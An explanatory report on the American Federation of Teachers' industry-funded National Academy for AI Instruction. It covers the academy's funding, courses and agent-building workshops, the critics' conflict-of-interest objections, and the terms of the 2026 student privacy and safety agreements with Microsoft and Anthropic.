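# The American Federation of Teachers and its National Academy for AI Instruction

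## What is the academy, who pays for it and what does it teach?

The National Academy for AI Instruction is a teacher training center in New York City. The American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a US labor union, founded it in July 2025 with its New York City affiliate, the United Federation of Teachers (UFT). The AI developers Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic pledged about $23 million to it. The academy plans to train 400,000 teachers by 2030 to use AI in their work and to handle its risks to students. The courses are free for union members, and teachers do most of the teaching.

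The AFT is the second-largest teachers' union in the country, after the National Education Association (NEA). The AFT (2026) put its membership at 1.875 million in September 2026, though it usually gives the round figure of 1.8 million. Besides schoolteachers, the union represents classroom aides, college faculty, nurses and government employees. It belongs to the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions.

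The UFT is the AFT's largest affiliate, with nearly 200,000 members. It bargains for most non-supervisory staff in New York City's public schools, from teachers to school secretaries. Its president is Michael Mulgrew. The academy is in the UFT's Manhattan headquarters.

Randi Weingarten, the AFT's president, negotiated with the companies and has been the academy's main public advocate. At a panel in June 2026, she said the academy should be neither a "cheerleader" for AI nor a "detractor", according to the union's account, *In the AI Revolution, Who Gets to Lead the Nation's Classrooms?* (Buyinza, 2026). A week earlier, she had called for a ban on AI tools that elementary school pupils use themselves.

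### From ChatGPT to the launch

The union was working on AI well before it had outside money to do so. In an email to supporters on launch day, the AFT traced its internal work back to November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. That work contributed to guardrails for classroom technology, which the union published in 2024. The AFL-CIO and Microsoft formed a partnership in December 2023, and through it the AFT and Microsoft began to work together on training. They held symposiums over two summers, but Weingarten said in the AFT's launch announcement that these "never reached critical mass".

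Weingarten traced the academy to the AFL-CIO partnership, but according to the same announcement, Roy Bahat was the first to propose it. Bahat is an AFT member who runs Bloomberg Beta, the venture capital arm of Bloomberg, and was to join the academy's board. Both accounts could be true if the early workshops came from the partnership and the idea of a permanent institution came from Bahat.

The union approached the companies. *Why OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic are funding millions in teacher training* (Gecker, 2025), an Associated Press article, reports that Weingarten met Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, in 2023 to discuss a partnership. She later went to OpenAI as well, to keep the training "agnostic" so that a session could use any firm's tools. She modeled the academy on the training centers where unions teach carpenters and electricians. In those trades, she told Route Fifty (*Will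 new AI academy help teachers or just improve tech's bottom line?*, 2025), companies come to the union to set the standards for the work.

Weingarten, Mulgrew and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed an agreement on June 10, 2025. The public launch followed on July 8 at UFT headquarters, where hundreds of teachers were attending a three-day course that included six hours on AI. The launch-day email also cited the Trump administration's hostility to public education. The same administration was urging companies to pay for AI education, and just before the launch, 68 businesses and nonprofits, including Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed a White House pledge to support it.

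### The money

Microsoft promised the academy $12.5 million over five years. OpenAI promised $10 million over the same period, with $8 million in cash and $2 million in kind. OpenAI's *Working with 400,000 teachers to shape the future of AI in schools* (2025) lists the in-kind support as engineering support, computing access and technical guidance. OpenAI also offered teachers and course developers early access to its technology and credits for building their own tools on its models.

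Anthropic's share was $500,000. AFT spokesperson Andrew Crook told CBS News that the money was for the first year (*Teachers union partners with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to launch AI-training academy*). The three companies' contributions add up to exactly $23 million, so this total, though described as a five-year figure, includes nothing from Anthropic after the first year. Microsoft provides 54% of the total, OpenAI 43% and Anthropic 2%.

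It is unclear whether Anthropic has renewed its funding, but it has stayed involved. In July 2026 it released a training program created with the AFT, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Launches Free ‘Claude for Teachers’ to Help US Educators*. In September it described itself as part of the academy in a statement quoted in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* (Sparks, 2026), though the quoted text does not mention a second payment. In November it signed a safety and privacy agreement with the two unions.

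These are small amounts for the companies. Microsoft counts its grant toward a $4 billion program of AI training, research and free tools, and the grant is about 0.3% of that total. In *Microsoft, OpenAI Partner With AFT to Train Teachers on AI* (Klein, 2025), Amelia Vance, president of the Public Interest Privacy Center, a nonprofit that advises educators on student data, found the academy's funding more meaningful than the White House pledge because it came with a dollar figure. The White House signatories had promised "resources" without saying how much or for whom.

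### What the money has to cover

At the launch, the AFT promised free training and curriculum to all its members, starting with those who work in kindergarten through high school. K-12 Dive reported that the academy would eventually open to educators outside the union too, with a focus on high-need districts. The target of 400,000 teachers is about a tenth of the country's total, and the AFT estimated that they would reach more than 7.2 million students.

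The $23 million comes to $57.50 for each of the 400,000 teachers, or $52.50 without OpenAI's in-kind contribution. That money also has to pay for fitting out the New York site and for further training hubs elsewhere. In a parallel deal with Microsoft, the NEA received $325,000 to develop short online courses and aimed to train at least 10,000 members in a school year, which is at most $32.50 each. Sums like these can pay for an online module or a seat in a large workshop, but not for much individual coaching.

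The target of 400,000 teachers over five years means training 80,000 a year. The in-person sessions that reporters have described drew about 50 people each. At that size, the academy would need 1,600 sessions a year, or more than four every day, including weekends and holidays. CBS News wrote that the union meant to train all 400,000 at the in-person facility, which can't be right. More hubs won't add capacity soon, since Crook expected them to open in 2030.

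So most of the 400,000 educators will have to learn online, or from colleagues who have taken a course. The AFT's announcement refers to "supporting" 400,000 educators, and OpenAI's to supporting them in developing "practical AI fluency". Neither defines its term, so the total could include both teachers who have watched one recorded webinar and teachers who have spent two days in Manhattan.

### The case for training

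The academy and its funders justify it mainly with surveys showing that teachers are adopting AI faster than they are being taught to use it. OpenAI cited a Gallup study in which six in ten educators already used an AI tool and estimated that it saved them an average of six hours a week. In a later survey by Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation, from May 2026, which Buyinza cites, nearly 70% of teachers said they had received no guidance on using AI for one-on-one instruction or tutoring, and 47% said the same about using it to make assignments and other materials. Those who did get guidance described it as informal.

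School districts, the local authorities that run public schools, had begun training their own staff on AI before the academy existed. The research firm RAND found that 23% of districts had trained teachers on AI by the fall of 2023 and 48% a year later, and it predicted that nearly three-quarters would have done so by the fall of 2025. If that forecast was roughly right, basic introductions to chatbots were already becoming common when the academy opened. The stronger argument for the academy is that teachers need better training, which the EdWeek Research Center's national survey supports. *Teachers Move Beyond AI Basics to More Sophisticated Instructional Uses* (Sparks, 2026) reports that the share of teachers using AI tools nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025, to about six in ten, but that most of them still used the tools for basic lesson plans and paperwork.

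Demand is also limited. When the same research center asked 651 teachers in February and March 2026 how eager they were to learn about integrating AI into their teaching, 13% answered "not at all" and 24% "slightly", according to Education Week's *More Schools Are Providing AI Training for Teachers. Is It Any Good?* (2026). A voluntary program will presumably draw mostly from the other 63%.

### Courses, tools and instructors

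Teachers can attend in person at UFT headquarters or at sessions the academy runs with AFT affiliates in other states. Members from elsewhere may join these sessions but pay for their own travel and lodging, according to the AFT's *Courses* page. Online modules are open to all AFT members. Share My Lesson, the AFT's site for teaching materials, also has recorded webinars and guides, along with resources from the three funders.

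By spring 2026 the academy had offered more than 20 trainings that count toward New York State's continuing-education requirement for teachers. The UFT's *National Academy for AI Instruction* page names a few of them, including a foundational course on AI and others on special education, students who are learning English, and "cognitive offloading", the habit of letting a machine do the thinking that a student needs to practice. Teachers can also earn badges, small credentials in a single topic such as writing prompts for lesson design, ethics and safety, or critical thinking.

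The academy's first seminar, in the fall of 2025, illustrates the introductory level. It lasted two days and had 55 participants, who began by reading the academy's mission statement aloud, according to *Teachers union debuts AI training partnership with big tech*. The program combined rules for safe and ethical use with hands-on practice. Trainers planned to show a few tools for teachers to use with students, but the union discouraged using chatbots with students because of worries about adolescents' mental health.

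A Saturday workshop in San Antonio that September was shorter and, from Gecker's description, more of a showcase. About 50 educators from a district with some 7,000 teachers came for three hours. They watched AI grade classwork and turn lesson plans into podcasts, then generated their own lesson plans. A first-grade teacher left with a plan for illustrated vocabulary cards in English and Spanish. A middle school teacher of English learners described using AI to rewrite hard passages at each student's reading level and translate them into languages such as Pashto.

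The academy teaches a fairly broad range of tools. Workshops in the summer of 2025 introduced Microsoft's Copilot and two products made for schools, MagicSchool and Khanmigo. The San Antonio group used ChatGPT, Copilot, Khanmigo and Gemini, which is made by Google, a company that doesn't fund the academy. The fall seminar covered Google's NotebookLM and a Microsoft agent tool. The AFT and the UFT say they endorse no product, though all three sets of tools included a Microsoft product and none included Anthropic's Claude.

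Most of the trainers come from schools. Vincent Pilato, who directs the academy, worked as an instructional technology specialist for more than 27 years and ran the UFT Teacher Center, the union's existing training arm. Kathy Torregrossa, who taught at both the New York launch and the San Antonio workshop, coordinates mentoring for the schools of Cranston, Rhode Island. Company staff play a supporting role. At the launch, a Microsoft product manager explained how to write prompts and argued that the skill carries over to any platform. John Holleran, an academy instructor, told Buyinza that the funders take no part in developing the courses.

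The academy also relies on teachers passing on what they learn. The UFT's *AI academy launches* describes Pilato's plan to immerse the Teacher Center's coaches in AI in the fall of 2025 and have them train colleagues in over 200 schools. In theory, this is the cheapest way to train many teachers, but it makes the quality of the training and the number of people trained hard to track.

### The session of March 18, 2026

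About 50 teachers came to UFT headquarters on March 18, 2026, to learn to build AI agents. A chatbot typically answers one request at a time, whereas an agent carries out a multistep task with some independence. Sparks, reporting for Education Week, gives the example of Jing Liang Guan, a science teacher in Brooklyn. An ordinary tool could write a lesson plan, but Guan wanted an agent that would test a lesson for gaps in content and confusing wording, and help improve the teaching over time.

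To build an agent, a teacher picks a task, sets the rules and tone, and directs the agent to sources the teacher trusts. Seth Reznik, a team lead at Microsoft's training program, told the reporter that narrowing the sources makes an agent less likely to invent facts or give shallow answers. Reznik works for a funder, but his reasoning is plausible, since an agent that draws on chosen documents has less room to make things up. The answers can still be wrong, so somebody has to choose good documents and check the results.

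Several participants built agents that write letters to parents. The teacher gives the agent real letters they have written, so that it can imitate their voice, along with details about particular families and the district's and union's guidelines on dealing with parents. The agent can then draft a letter about a field trip, a failing grade or a discipline problem, tailored to the student and with suggested next steps. Participants thought agents did best at this kind of task, because the rules are clear. Some experts urged caution about it. A teacher who no longer writes the letters may remember less about the students, and this would be hard to notice because the letters would still sound personal.

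The special education teachers had a harder problem with sensitive data. Yasheema Cook teaches 12th graders with autism, intellectual disabilities and other needs, and was building agents to draft and monitor their individualized education programs, the plans that US schools must keep for students with disabilities. An agent's suggestions become more useful when it has more information about a student's disability, but this requires the teacher to share more sensitive data. New York City's schools had planned to publish formal AI guidance that month but had not yet done so. Participants said it wasn't always clear which data could identify a student, and that this varied from tool to tool. Jennifer Watters, a third-grade teacher in Queens, had switched from ChatGPT to Claude a month earlier over data privacy, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model for domestic surveillance.

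Prompting technique doesn't resolve this, though it helps partly to leave names out, as Vance suggested when the academy launched. A teacher can ask for reading goals for "a 5th grader with dyslexia" without saying who the child is. This is much harder with an agent that follows one student's daily progress. The remaining risk depends on what the companies may do with the data, which is the subject of the privacy standard the academy later negotiated.

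### How many teachers so far

There seems to be no public count of the teachers the academy has trained. The sessions with known attendance drew roughly 50 people each, apart from the launch at UFT headquarters, which drew hundreds. If each of the 20-odd credit-bearing trainings ran once with 50 people, the total by spring 2026 would be around 1,000. This is a very rough guess, because some courses may have run many times and it leaves out the online modules, the sessions in other states and anyone the Teacher Center's coaches have taught.

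The academy could start slowly and still meet its target, but it would have to speed up before long. At an even pace from September 2025, it would have reached about 100,000 teachers by early December 2026. To be near that figure, it would need tens of thousands of online enrollments, and the AFT would have an obvious reason to announce such a number. The AFT has not done so, which suggests but doesn't prove that the academy is well behind an even pace.

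There is even less evidence on quality. OpenAI promised professional development with "measurable impact" in its launch post, and the AFT spoke of refining its tools through classroom feedback. The published accounts mostly rest on what volunteer participants said on the day, and many of them were pleased. A special education teacher at the fall seminar said AI had cut preparation for some units from hours or days to minutes, but was describing experience from before the course. Neither Gecker nor Sparks cites an outside evaluation, and it isn't clear that anyone has done one.

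## Does industry money compromise the academy?

No public evidence shows that Microsoft, OpenAI or Anthropic has changed what the academy teaches. But the grant contracts don't appear to be public, so outsiders mostly have to rely on the union's account. Critics have a stronger case when they point out that the funders have an obvious commercial interest in schools and that the AFT's president has helped to promote one of their products.

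### The terms

According to Gecker, the AFT's terms are that educators design and lead the training, the unions own the course materials, and sessions use tools from several companies. On July 22, 2025, the AFT's executive council added further assurances in *On the Formation of a National Academy for AI Instruction*. It promised that the AFT would remain the "lead educational voice" and that educators would have strong representation on decision-making bodies. This was two weeks after the academy became public and six weeks after Weingarten signed the agreement with Sam Altman.

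The NEA got nearly the same terms for its own Microsoft grant. Daaiyah Bilal, the NEA's senior director of education policy, told Gecker that the union had drawn up its deal "very surgically" because it knew what a technology company could gain. The two unions differ mainly in how much they depend on the money. Microsoft promised the AFT 38 times as much as the NEA. If Microsoft pulled out, the NEA would lose a set of online courses, while the academy would lose more than half of its pledged funding. The AFT owns its course materials and could go on using them, but it would need someone else to pay for the teaching.

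### Customers

Audrey Watters, who writes critically about educational technology, called the academy a "storefront". She argued, Route Fifty reported, that teaching teachers to use Microsoft's tools helps Microsoft more than it helps students. Benjamin Riley, the founder of the think tank Cognitive Resonance, also saw an attempt to gain market share. Trevor Griffey, a lecturer in labor studies at UCLA, warned that the companies could use such deals to market AI to students, according to Route Fifty's *National AI training hub for educators to open*.

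The funders' other activities support this reading. Microsoft's $4 billion program includes free access to Copilot for every school district and community college in Washington State. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teachers in November 2025. Anthropic launched Claude for Teachers in July 2026 and has since made it free to verified teachers through July 2028. In August, Anthropic's *Claude for Teachers, now available for U.S. K-12 schools and districts* (2026) announced a free year for districts too. Google, which doesn't fund the academy, has committed $1 billion to AI education and job training, including free use of Gemini for American high schools.

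A company that can give its software to a whole state doesn't need workshops of 50 people to find users, so the union's name is probably worth more to the funders than the training. Alex Kotran, who runs the AI Education Project, told Route Fifty that district leaders are often unsure whether a union will let its members attend a training under contract rules. The AFT's involvement largely removes that doubt.

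The companies play down the commercial side. Microsoft's Naria Santa Lucia told Route Fifty that the partnership wasn't about Microsoft's technology. Drew Bent, who leads Anthropic's education work, said his team has no revenue goals (Langreo, 2026, *Anthropic Launches Claude for Teachers. Why Some Critics Are Concerned*). That may well be true of the team, but a free product can still win the company paying customers later. Riley is less sure than other critics that there is much money to be made. In July 2026 he wrote in Cognitive Resonance's *Why is Claude for Teachers?* that schools offer very little money and that he couldn't see why Anthropic had entered the market.

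The union says its training isn't tied to a single company's product. Rob Weil, the AFT's director of research, policy and field programs, told Route Fifty that developers "don't get to engage with us" unless they accept this. The workshops partly support his claim, since they have covered Google's tools as well as the funders'. The range of tools is a little narrower than it looks, because Khanmigo runs on Microsoft technology. More importantly, teaching several companies' products only addresses the worry that the academy favors one of them. All of the companies still benefit if the training leads teachers to use more AI.

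### Knowledge of the classroom

Kathleen Day, a lecturer at Johns Hopkins Carey Business School, asked "Who's training who?", arguing that teachers who explain how they would use a product give its maker valuable information. Gerry Petrella, a Microsoft policy manager, more or less agreed, telling Route Fifty that companies would improve their products with educators' feedback.

Nobody disputes that the companies learn something from teachers. Weil sees this as a benefit to teachers, because it gives them influence over how AI works in schools. The same conversation between a teacher and a product manager can inform the company and give the teacher influence. Whether this is a fair exchange depends on whether the companies act on what teachers ask for, and the record is mixed. Weingarten said in May 2026 that the funders had been slow to accept the union's safety standards because they would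 have to change their products (Sparks, 2026, *Teachers’ Union’s AI Plan Seeks ‘Big Tech Tax,’ Elementary Screen Bans*).

Education blogger Nancy Bailey (2025) argues in *The TROUBLING Teacher Union Connection to Open AI, Microsoft, and Anthropic* that companies in schools have always had other motives, such as collecting students' personal data. Bailey offers no evidence that the academy supplies student records, which are not the same as workshop feedback. The risk to student data comes when teachers use the products afterwards, and the union has tried to address it through its privacy agreements.

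### The freedom to say no

Some of the sharpest criticism has come from inside the AFT. On September 17, 2025, representative bodies of the Los Angeles and San Francisco teachers' unions passed resolutions against accepting the $23 million. The AFT's California affiliate, CFT, followed on October 4, calling the money a "massive conflict of interest" that undermines members trying to keep untested AI out of their workplaces or to stop employers from replacing staff with it (CFT, 2025). CFT also barred its staff and officers from taking part in events sponsored by education technology companies, and required them to get its executive council's approval before helping with any AFT initiative that such companies subsidize.

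A union local has a harder time persuading a school board to reject an AI tutor if the board can answer that the tutor's maker pays for the union's academy.

Emily Cherkin and Denise Champney's *An Uncomfortable Union* (2026) compares the grant to Philip Morris paying for courses on treating nicotine addiction. In the case they cite, a course played down nicotine's effects on the teenage brain. They don't cite an academy course that similarly plays down the harms of AI. The academy has a course on cognitive offloading, one of the harms that critics worry about most.

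They also cited a precedent, the money the AFT took from the Gates Foundation between 2009 and 2014. Weingarten ended that arrangement after members objected to the foundation's influence on education policy. Cherkin and Champney put the total at almost $11 million, while *American Federation of Teachers (AFT) Partnerships with Ed Tech Companies, 2022-25*, a compilation of public sources on an academic-labor blog, puts it at over $7.3 million.

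Weingarten made the case for engagement at a labor conference in January 2024. According to the same compilation, she said that technology companies had tried to replace teachers about 20 years earlier, failed, and learned that they could not make money without educators. She concluded that the union should help design the tools, even if that meant working with people it disliked.

The money doesn't seem to have silenced the union since then. In May 2026 Weingarten called for a ban on student-facing AI in elementary schools and a tax on large technology companies. Delegates to the AFT's convention adopted both positions on July 18 in *Preparing for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. A tax would cost the funders far more than they have given the academy.

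The limits on classroom AI are a weaker test of independence because they mostly don't apply to the tools that teachers use themselves. The academy teaches those tools, and Anthropic offers them to schools. Anthropic doesn't allow anyone under 18 to use Claude, so an elementary school ban costs it almost nothing.

The convention's book of proposals (AFT, 2026) also included a resolution attacking the partnerships directly, submitted by the Washington Teachers' Union, the AFT's local in the District of Columbia. The local wrote that ties to AI companies were "corrupting the image and credibility of our union" and making it harder to demand strict regulation. It wanted the AFT to press for a halt to AI use until strict rules were in place.

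The committee in charge backed the leadership's resolution instead and marked the Washington text as precluded by it, according to the AFT's *Committee Reports on Constitutional Amendments and Resolutions* (2026). The final text adds a passage on workers' right to refuse unsafe or untested AI, closely following a proposal from the Illinois affiliate. The resolution contains none of the Washington local's criticism and commits the AFT to promoting the academy as a "trusted, educator-led initiative".

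### Whether AI belongs in schools at all

Bailey asked why teachers, many of whom know educational technology well, couldn't write their own plans for AI together. Bailey also argued that schools have bought technology for decades without better results, and that teachers should decide whether and how to use AI before signing up to the companies' objectives. Disappointing national test scores are poor evidence that technology hasn't helped, since many other things affect them. But teachers can plan for AI without the companies designing the work for them. A committee of 67 AFT members had already drafted the union's classroom guardrails in 2024.

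Riley doubted that members wanted AI training and suggested that the union help teachers understand how learning works. An opinion writer in Government Technology found it hard to trust AI companies to fund honest advice about when not to use AI.

Weil replied that AI is not going away and that students will need it at work. Weingarten had similarly written in the AFT's launch-day email that AI was already in schools and that educators should shape how it is used. This is a good reason to teach teachers about AI, but it leaves open how much they should use it, and a course could reasonably spend most of its time on what to avoid. The academy covers some of what to avoid, but the published accounts of its workshops are mainly about making things with AI.

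### Was there other money?

Weingarten told Gecker that "there is no one else who is helping us with this". Zarek Drozda, director of Data Science 4 Everyone, a coalition that promotes data science education, welcomed the companies' money because the federal government was cutting education funding.

The union itself seems to regard company money as second best. Its May 2026 plan asks the federal government to develop teacher training independent of AI developers, and the July resolution calls for research on AI's effects "free from corporate influence or industry funding". If research needs that protection, training seems to need it too.

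Even without public money, the AFT had a choice. According to the academic-labor compilation, the union collected $220 million in dues in the year to mid-2024, ran a $3 million surplus and held $60 million in investments. The companies' $23 million works out at $4.6 million a year, which is about 2% of those dues, or 21 cents a month for each of the union's 1.8 million members. The annual amount is more than the surplus, so without it the union would have had to raise dues, cut other spending or build a smaller academy.

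The executive council had expected a wider range of supporters, including philanthropic organizations and public partners. The National Academy for AI Instruction's *Partnerships* page lists only the two unions and the three companies as partners.

### Weingarten and Claude for Teachers

Anthropic launched Claude for Teachers on July 14, 2026, four days before the convention adopted its AI resolution. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude for Teachers*, quoted Weingarten as saying it was important that Anthropic was "committing to these principles", meaning the privacy and safety standards the union was developing. She also described the product as "a tool designed by and for educators".

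Anthropic had not signed the standards at that point. Education Week (2026) reported that the union was still negotiating with the company in September. The two did not reach an agreement until November.

The product's launch also drew criticism over privacy. Anthropic suggested that teachers could upload student rosters, diagnostic data and attendance for Claude to analyze, and said the product protected student information in line with the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), the federal law on student records. Amelia Vance told Langreo that a company can't declare itself compliant with FERPA, because the law applies to school districts, and that teachers can very rarely consent to sharing student data on their own. Mark Racine, a former technology leader in Boston's public schools, objected that Anthropic had skipped the district officials who vet such tools. Riley mocked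 Weingarten for lending the words "Gold Standard" to the product.

Within a week, Anthropic added a note about district and state policies. On August 28 it rewrote the examples to use data that didn't identify students, and explained that using identifiable records requires authorization from a school or district.

This episode is the best public evidence the critics have. The AFT says it endorses no product, but most readers would take Weingarten's words as an endorsement. It doesn't follow that the grant paid for them. Anthropic's share of the academy's money was tiny, and Weingarten had another motive, since praising a commitment publicly makes it harder to back out of. KEYT's *Anthropic unveils Claude for Teachers*, a story by the education news site Chalkbeat, described Weingarten as "walking a tightrope" on AI. Outsiders can't tell which motive was at work, which is the trouble with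 a conflict of interest.

Anthropic worked with the AFT to create the module for people who train other teachers, and released it alongside the product. The module is free to reuse and not tied to any one model, and it may not be an academy course. But it also complicates the union's claim about who writes the training, because a funder helped write this AFT material.

### A safety deal with the academy's own funder

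On October 17, 2026, the World Socialist Web Site published Renae Cassimeda's *AFT President Weingarten’s AI “safety standard” is a corporatist pact with Microsoft*, which attacks the safety agreement that the academy had signed with Microsoft in September. The site belongs to the International Committee of the Fourth International, a Trotskyist organization whose American party is the Socialist Equality Party. The site is hostile to union leaderships in general, which it regards as partners of business and the state, so its criticism of Weingarten was largely predictable.

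Cassimeda's main charge still deserves an answer. If Microsoft broke its promises, the academy would have to take action against its own largest funder.

Other parts of the article go too far. Cassimeda wrote that the academy aims to train teachers on the companies' products, but its workshops also include Google tools. She also wrote that no educators in the union voted on the deal or were consulted. Convention delegates had voted in July to develop and implement standards of this kind, though there is no sign that members voted on the agreement itself. A funder that wanted a compliant union would have little reason to sign legally binding limits on its own products unless those limits were weak. Cassimeda argues that they are, but whether she is right depends on the text of the agreement.

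### What would count as evidence

The grant contracts would be the most useful documents because they could show whether a funder may review courses, stop payments at will or use the union's name in its marketing. Course drafts with company comments would also help, as would any record of the academy dropping a topic after a complaint.

None of this seems to be available. In August 2025 the academic-labor compilation found no public contracts and no full account of the money, and noted that the AFT keeps its executive council's minutes private. Two months later, CFT called for full transparency about the partnerships. For now, the main assurance about the curriculum comes from people who work for the union or the academy. Weingarten said in May 2026 that the companies had "kept their promises" not to influence it.

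Large unions must report their finances each year on the U.S. Department of Labor's *Form LM-2 Labor Organization Annual Report* (2026). The AFT's report for the year to June 30, 2025, ends eight days before the academy's launch. The next report could show company payments that passed through the AFT's accounts, but probably not the conditions attached to them.

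## What do the agreements with Microsoft and Anthropic require?

Microsoft and Anthropic have agreed not to train AI models on what students and teachers enter into their education products. They have also accepted limits on how long they keep that data and on what the products may do. A district can enforce these promises only once they are part of its own contract. The promises don't cover general-purpose software, even when schools use it.

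Brad Smith and Randi Weingarten signed the Microsoft agreement on September 7, 2026, and announced it two days later. It is a 31-page memorandum, the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) ("the Standard"). Anthropic signed its own version, which took effect on November 10.

### How a district gets the protections

The memorandum is a contract between the academy and Microsoft. School districts aren't parties to it, but Microsoft promises to offer the protections to any US district that asks. A district that adds them to its own contract with Microsoft can enforce them itself. If Microsoft commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it, the district can end the contract and seek damages.

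The signed text binds Microsoft only toward customers who have "opted in", so a district that does nothing isn't covered. Districts have been able to opt in since November 1, without renegotiating or renewing a contract, according to Microsoft's fact sheet *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools*. Smith suggested that coverage was automatic when he said in ABC News' *Microsoft commits to sweeping AI privacy rules for students* (2026), an Associated Press story, that the standards would apply from that date to all schools with Microsoft contracts.

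The Standard sets no fines. A district has the remedies its contract and the law already provide, so if the contract caps damages, as software contracts often do, the cap probably still applies.

### The ten principles

In the Microsoft text, the principles are:

1. The company may not train AI on student or educator data, with one exception for safety.
2. It may collect only the data a product needs. Keystroke logging, long-term profiling and biometrics require the district's written approval.
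3. The district and its students own their data. The company may not sell it or use it for advertising.
4. People must be able to review an AI system's decisions, and companion features are banned.
5. The company must hold outside security certifications, report breaches and answer for violations.
6. It must hire outsiders to test its security every year and hold its subcontractors to the same rules.
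7. It must publish plain-language guides for families within 90 days.
8. Products must work for students with disabilities and those learning English, and everyone on a subscription gets the same features.
9. Districts get notice of major new features, can switch them off, and can take their data to a competitor at no charge.
10. The bans on training and on selling data outlast the contract.

The union's summary sometimes overstated the terms. The AFT announced that "students can never be tracked", but the text allows behavioral tracking if a district approves it in writing.

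### The training ban

The ban applies to "Covered Data", meaning any information tied to an identifiable student, plus whatever educators and administrators generate when they use the products. This data includes prompts, answers, uploaded files and anything Microsoft derives from them. The ban still applies if Microsoft removes names or uses student work to generate artificial training data. It also covers data the company collected before signing.

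The exception lets Microsoft process this data to detect dangers such as self-harm, grooming, threats of violence and security attacks. Microsoft may use only the minimum necessary and must delete or de-identify the data once the purpose is served. It may also use the data to improve a particular safety classifier, a program that flags dangerous messages, but not a general model. Microsoft bears the burden of proof.

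Some exception of this kind makes sense, since a filter trained without examples of how children write about self-harm will probably miss some of those children. But Microsoft is allowed to build safety functions into a broader model, provided it uses the data only for safety. If the filter and the chatbot are parts of one model, an outsider would struggle to tell whether student data had improved only the filter.

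More generally, the ban's weak point is how compliance is checked. According to the AP story, the agreement requires third-party audits for compliance. But the listed certifications cover a company's general management of security, privacy and AI, and none of them tests whether a pupil's essay ended up in a training set. To check that, the academy can ask for a yearly statement signed by a senior Microsoft officer and for records of how the company used the safety exception.

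### Deletion and breaches

When a district orders a deletion, Microsoft has 180 days to remove the data from its active systems. It must delete backup copies within a purge cycle of at most 180 days. If one period follows the other, a copy could survive for almost a year. Legal holds and safety investigations can delay deletion further.

Microsoft must tell a district about a confirmed or reasonably suspected breach within 72 hours of learning of it. The district then has to inform families.

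The text is inconsistent about how long the duty to report breaches lasts, though Sparks described it as permanent. Under Principle 9, it lasts as long as the company or a subcontractor holds the data. Under Principle 10, it ends two years after the contract does, or earlier if the company no longer has the data. A district adding the terms to its contract would be better off using the version in Principle 9.

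### What the software may do

No covered system may make decisions for educators or students without allowing for meaningful human review or prior approval. The memorandum also requires the academy to teach educators not to use AI in five ways, including grading without human review, automated discipline and automated placement in special education. The Standard imposes no obligations on districts, so a district that opts in hasn't promised to avoid any of these uses.

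The ban on companion features is stricter. Microsoft may not give any user in a participating district features designed to simulate friendship, foster emotional attachment, encourage the disclosure of sensitive information or keep students engaged longer than a task requires, and no administrator can waive this. The ban depends on what a feature is designed to do, so an ordinary homework assistant that a lonely student starts to confide in probably wouldn't violate it.

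The memorandum distinguishes between an agent producing information and taking action. If a feature can act outside Microsoft's systems on a student's behalf, for instance by sending a message or making a purchase, it must be off by default. An administrator can turn it on, with limited permissions, human oversight and a log of its actions. The default doesn't apply to agents that act for teachers, like those that participants built at the academy in March.

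### Products and data outside the Standard

The Standard covers only generative AI products that are "primarily designed and marketed" for students, educators and administrators, and that people sign in to under a school's agreement with the company. It excludes general-purpose software for productivity, communication, search and other work, even if a school has licensed it.

The largest gap in the memorandum is probably that it does not list the products it covers. Much of what Microsoft sells to schools is office software that it also sells to everyone else. Copilot may or may not be covered, depending on the version and how Microsoft markets it. A district would be wise to get product names in writing when it opts in.

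Another exception covers telemetry, meaning technical data about how a product runs, with anything that could reasonably identify a person removed. Microsoft may use telemetry to fix bugs and improve products, but not for advertising, profiling or training generative models. Other kinds of model aren't mentioned, so Microsoft could presumably use telemetry to train one that predicts when its servers will be overloaded.

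Sparks pointed to research in which AI models re-identified people in anonymized data by combining small details, and imagined how this could happen in a school. A pupil's essay mentions a family fight on vacation in Maine, and a teacher separately asks for help writing to a child whose parents are divorcing after such a trip, which together could reveal who the child is. Essays and prompts aren't technical data, so this shouldn't happen through telemetry. But one line of the training ban permits using de-identified data "for Telemetry Data", and a company could try to read that as permission to remove names from student work and reuse it. The definition of telemetry counts against that reading, though one more sentence would have ruled it out.

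### One prompt in three settings

An eighth grader might sign in to a Microsoft writing tool for classrooms, type that his parents are separating and he can't concentrate, and ask for help with the second paragraph of his essay.

If a student's district has opted in, the student's prompt and the answer are Covered Data. Microsoft can't use them to train a general model or build a profile of the student, and it can't sell them. A safety system may scan the message for signs of self-harm, and Microsoft may keep the message for as long as that purpose requires. Otherwise, the district decides when the message is deleted. If the tool has a memory, the student can see what it has stored about them, erase it or turn the memory off. If Microsoft trained a chatbot on the message, the district could go to court. The student's parents aren't parties to the contract and would have to rely on the district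 or on other laws.

If the district hasn't opted in, he sees the same tool and gets the same answer. His protection comes from the district's existing contract and federal and state law. Microsoft's ordinary terms may also rule out training on his message, but if they didn't, the company could train on it without breaking the Standard.

In the third case the district has opted in, but he types the message into a general-purpose assistant that the school licenses for office work. The Standard doesn't apply, so he is in the same position as the pupil whose district never opted in. Neither he nor his teacher is likely to know which kind of product he is using.

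### If Microsoft breaks the agreement or leaves

If the academy believes that Microsoft has broken the memorandum, the two sides must first discuss a remedy. Microsoft then gets a "reasonable" time to fix the problem, with no set number of days. While Microsoft is working diligently on a fix, the academy can't expel it merely for not having finished. Disputes go to senior representatives of both sides. After these steps, the academy or the AFT can revoke Microsoft's participation and announce it, normally after giving the company five business days to comment. Either can skip these steps and ask a court for an injunction if needed to stop serious ongoing harm or banned training.

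The academy's main sanction is therefore bad publicity, which it would have to direct at its own largest funder. The World Socialist Web Site's charge that the limits are weak is fair for this part of the agreement, but much less fair for the training ban or for the remedies available to a district that has opted in.

The principles run for two years, until September 2028, unless both sides renew them in writing. Microsoft can leave earlier on 60 days' notice. If a district has already added the terms to its contract, they should continue to apply until that contract ends, because it is a separate agreement. The memorandum confirms this for companies the academy expels, but doesn't address companies that leave by choice.

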